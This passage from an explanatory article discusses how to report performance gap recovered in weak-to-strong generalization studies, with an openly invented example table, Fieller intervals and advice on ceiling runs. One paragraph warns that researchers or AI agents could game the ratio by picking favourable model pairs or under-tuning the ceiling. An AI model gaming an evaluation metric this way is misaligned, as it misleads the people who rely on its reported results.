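| Science | 62.0 (1.1) | 66.1 (1.1) | 71.6 (1.1) | 78.1 (1.0) | 9.6 (1.1) | 16.1 (1.1) | 15 | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.72) |
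| Sentiment | 88.0 (0.7) | 88.3 (0.7) | 88.6 (0.7) | 88.9 (0.7) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.9 (0.8) | 1.1 | Not estimable |
| Average of both | 75.0 (0.7) | 77.2 (0.6) | 80.1 (0.6) | 83.5 (0.6) | 5.1 (0.7) | 8.5 (0.7) | 12 | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.74) |

The accompanying paragraph might read:

> Each task had 2,000 held-out questions, five supervisors with one student each, and five ceiling runs. Standard errors cover the choice of questions and the training seeds, but not the choice of pretrained models or the data split. The standard error of C − S is 1.1 points for science and 0.8 for sentiment. PGR intervals use Fieller's method. We searched 12 training settings for the ceiling models, using correct labels, and 12 for the students, using weak labels. The method was the best of six on separate development questions, and accuracy was the only scoring scale we used. We preregistered that we would calculate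 overall PGR from the average scores, set no minimum gap, and mark PGR as not estimable wherever the Fieller interval was unbounded. On science, the student recovered 60% of the gap and beat the prompted model by 5.5 points (95% interval 3.3 to 7.7). On sentiment, the gap was 0.9 points (−0.7 to 2.5), so the data do not rule out any value of PGR. The student's gain was 0.6 points (−0.8 to 2.0), too uncertain to show whether the method helped.

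The sentiment scores would give a PGR of 0.67, which might lead a reader to conclude that the method works better on sentiment than on science. The sentiment row still belongs in the table, because leaving out tasks with unbounded intervals would bias the remaining results. It also counts towards the average, although science supplies 95% of the combined gap and so largely determines the overall PGR.

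### Should papers keep the ratio at all?

Supporters of PGR value it because it puts different tasks on one scale and gives researchers a clear goal. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, had one number to raise. A fraction is also easier to explain than three accuracies, as in "the student recovered 60% of the gap." In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the Network agree that non-specialists should be able to understand the key elements of a report.

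A paper can instead report raw differences or plot all three scores. These don't become unstable when the gap is small, and they show whether a change came from the student, the supervisor or the ceiling. Some research questions don't need a ratio. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) looks for a way to predict, without using correct labels, how well students will do. In each experiment, the researchers kept the strong model fixed and varied the supervisor, in one case pairing Qwen-7B with 28 smaller language models, so they could compare the students' errors directly.

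With the same task, supervisor and ceiling, the method with the best student score also has the best PGR. Researchers or AI agents could therefore aim to raise the student's score instead, which weakens the argument that PGR gives them a clear goal. A shared ratio can also encourage gaming, since a team could raise its PGR by choosing a favourable pair of models or putting little effort into the ceiling. The Canadian post accepts that standardisation makes results easier to compare, but warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming.

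A better reason to keep PGR is that it helps readers compare results across tasks. Readers who see only raw differences will probably calculate PGR themselves, without an uncertainty interval. Papers should therefore report PGR as a secondary figure beside the raw scores, and omit it where the gap is too uncertain.

A plot of gain against gap, like the one used to picture Fieller's method, can show both. Each task is one point, and its PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Tasks with small gaps lie near the origin, where the error bars show that many different slopes are possible. Readers can also see whether the points follow a single line through the origin, as they should if one PGR describes all the tasks.

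### When repeated ceiling runs are too expensive

A practical objection to this list is that each repeated ceiling run requires fine-tuning the strong model again. A team with a limited budget may prefer to use that compute to test another method. The Network recommends balancing statistical power against cost, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

Ceiling runs add less work when several methods are compared, because one set can serve every method tested on the same task and model, unless a method changes the ceiling itself. A single run may also be enough when the gap is wide. If the invented study had only one ceiling run on science, and accuracy varied between such runs with a standard deviation of one point, the interval for PGR would widen only from 0.48–0.72 to 0.47–0.74.

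Researchers can't tell from one run how much the ceiling varies. They could estimate the variation from repeated runs of a smaller model and state where the estimate came from, although a larger model may behave differently. They can also report how PGR would change if the ceiling were higher. If the science ceiling were two points higher, the student's PGR would be 0.53 instead of 0.60. This calculation needs no extra training, and it applies whether the measured ceiling is too low because of poor tuning or bad luck.

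Standard errors for the choice of test questions take almost no compute either. The evaluation software described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calculates them by default, because its developers think researchers often leave out uncertainty to save effort. These standard errors don't cover variation between training runs, so a paper that relies on them should describe its PGR as applying only to the models trained.

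A team can also report measures that don't need a ceiling, such as the student's gain over its supervisor, its lead over the prompted strong model, or the outperforming ratio of Dong and colleagues, who use the ceiling only as a reference point for PGR. On a task like sentiment in the invented study, PGR would be inestimable with 2,000 test questions, even with unlimited ceiling runs. Adding test questions would help more than adding ceiling runs there, since it would also make the student's gain more precise.
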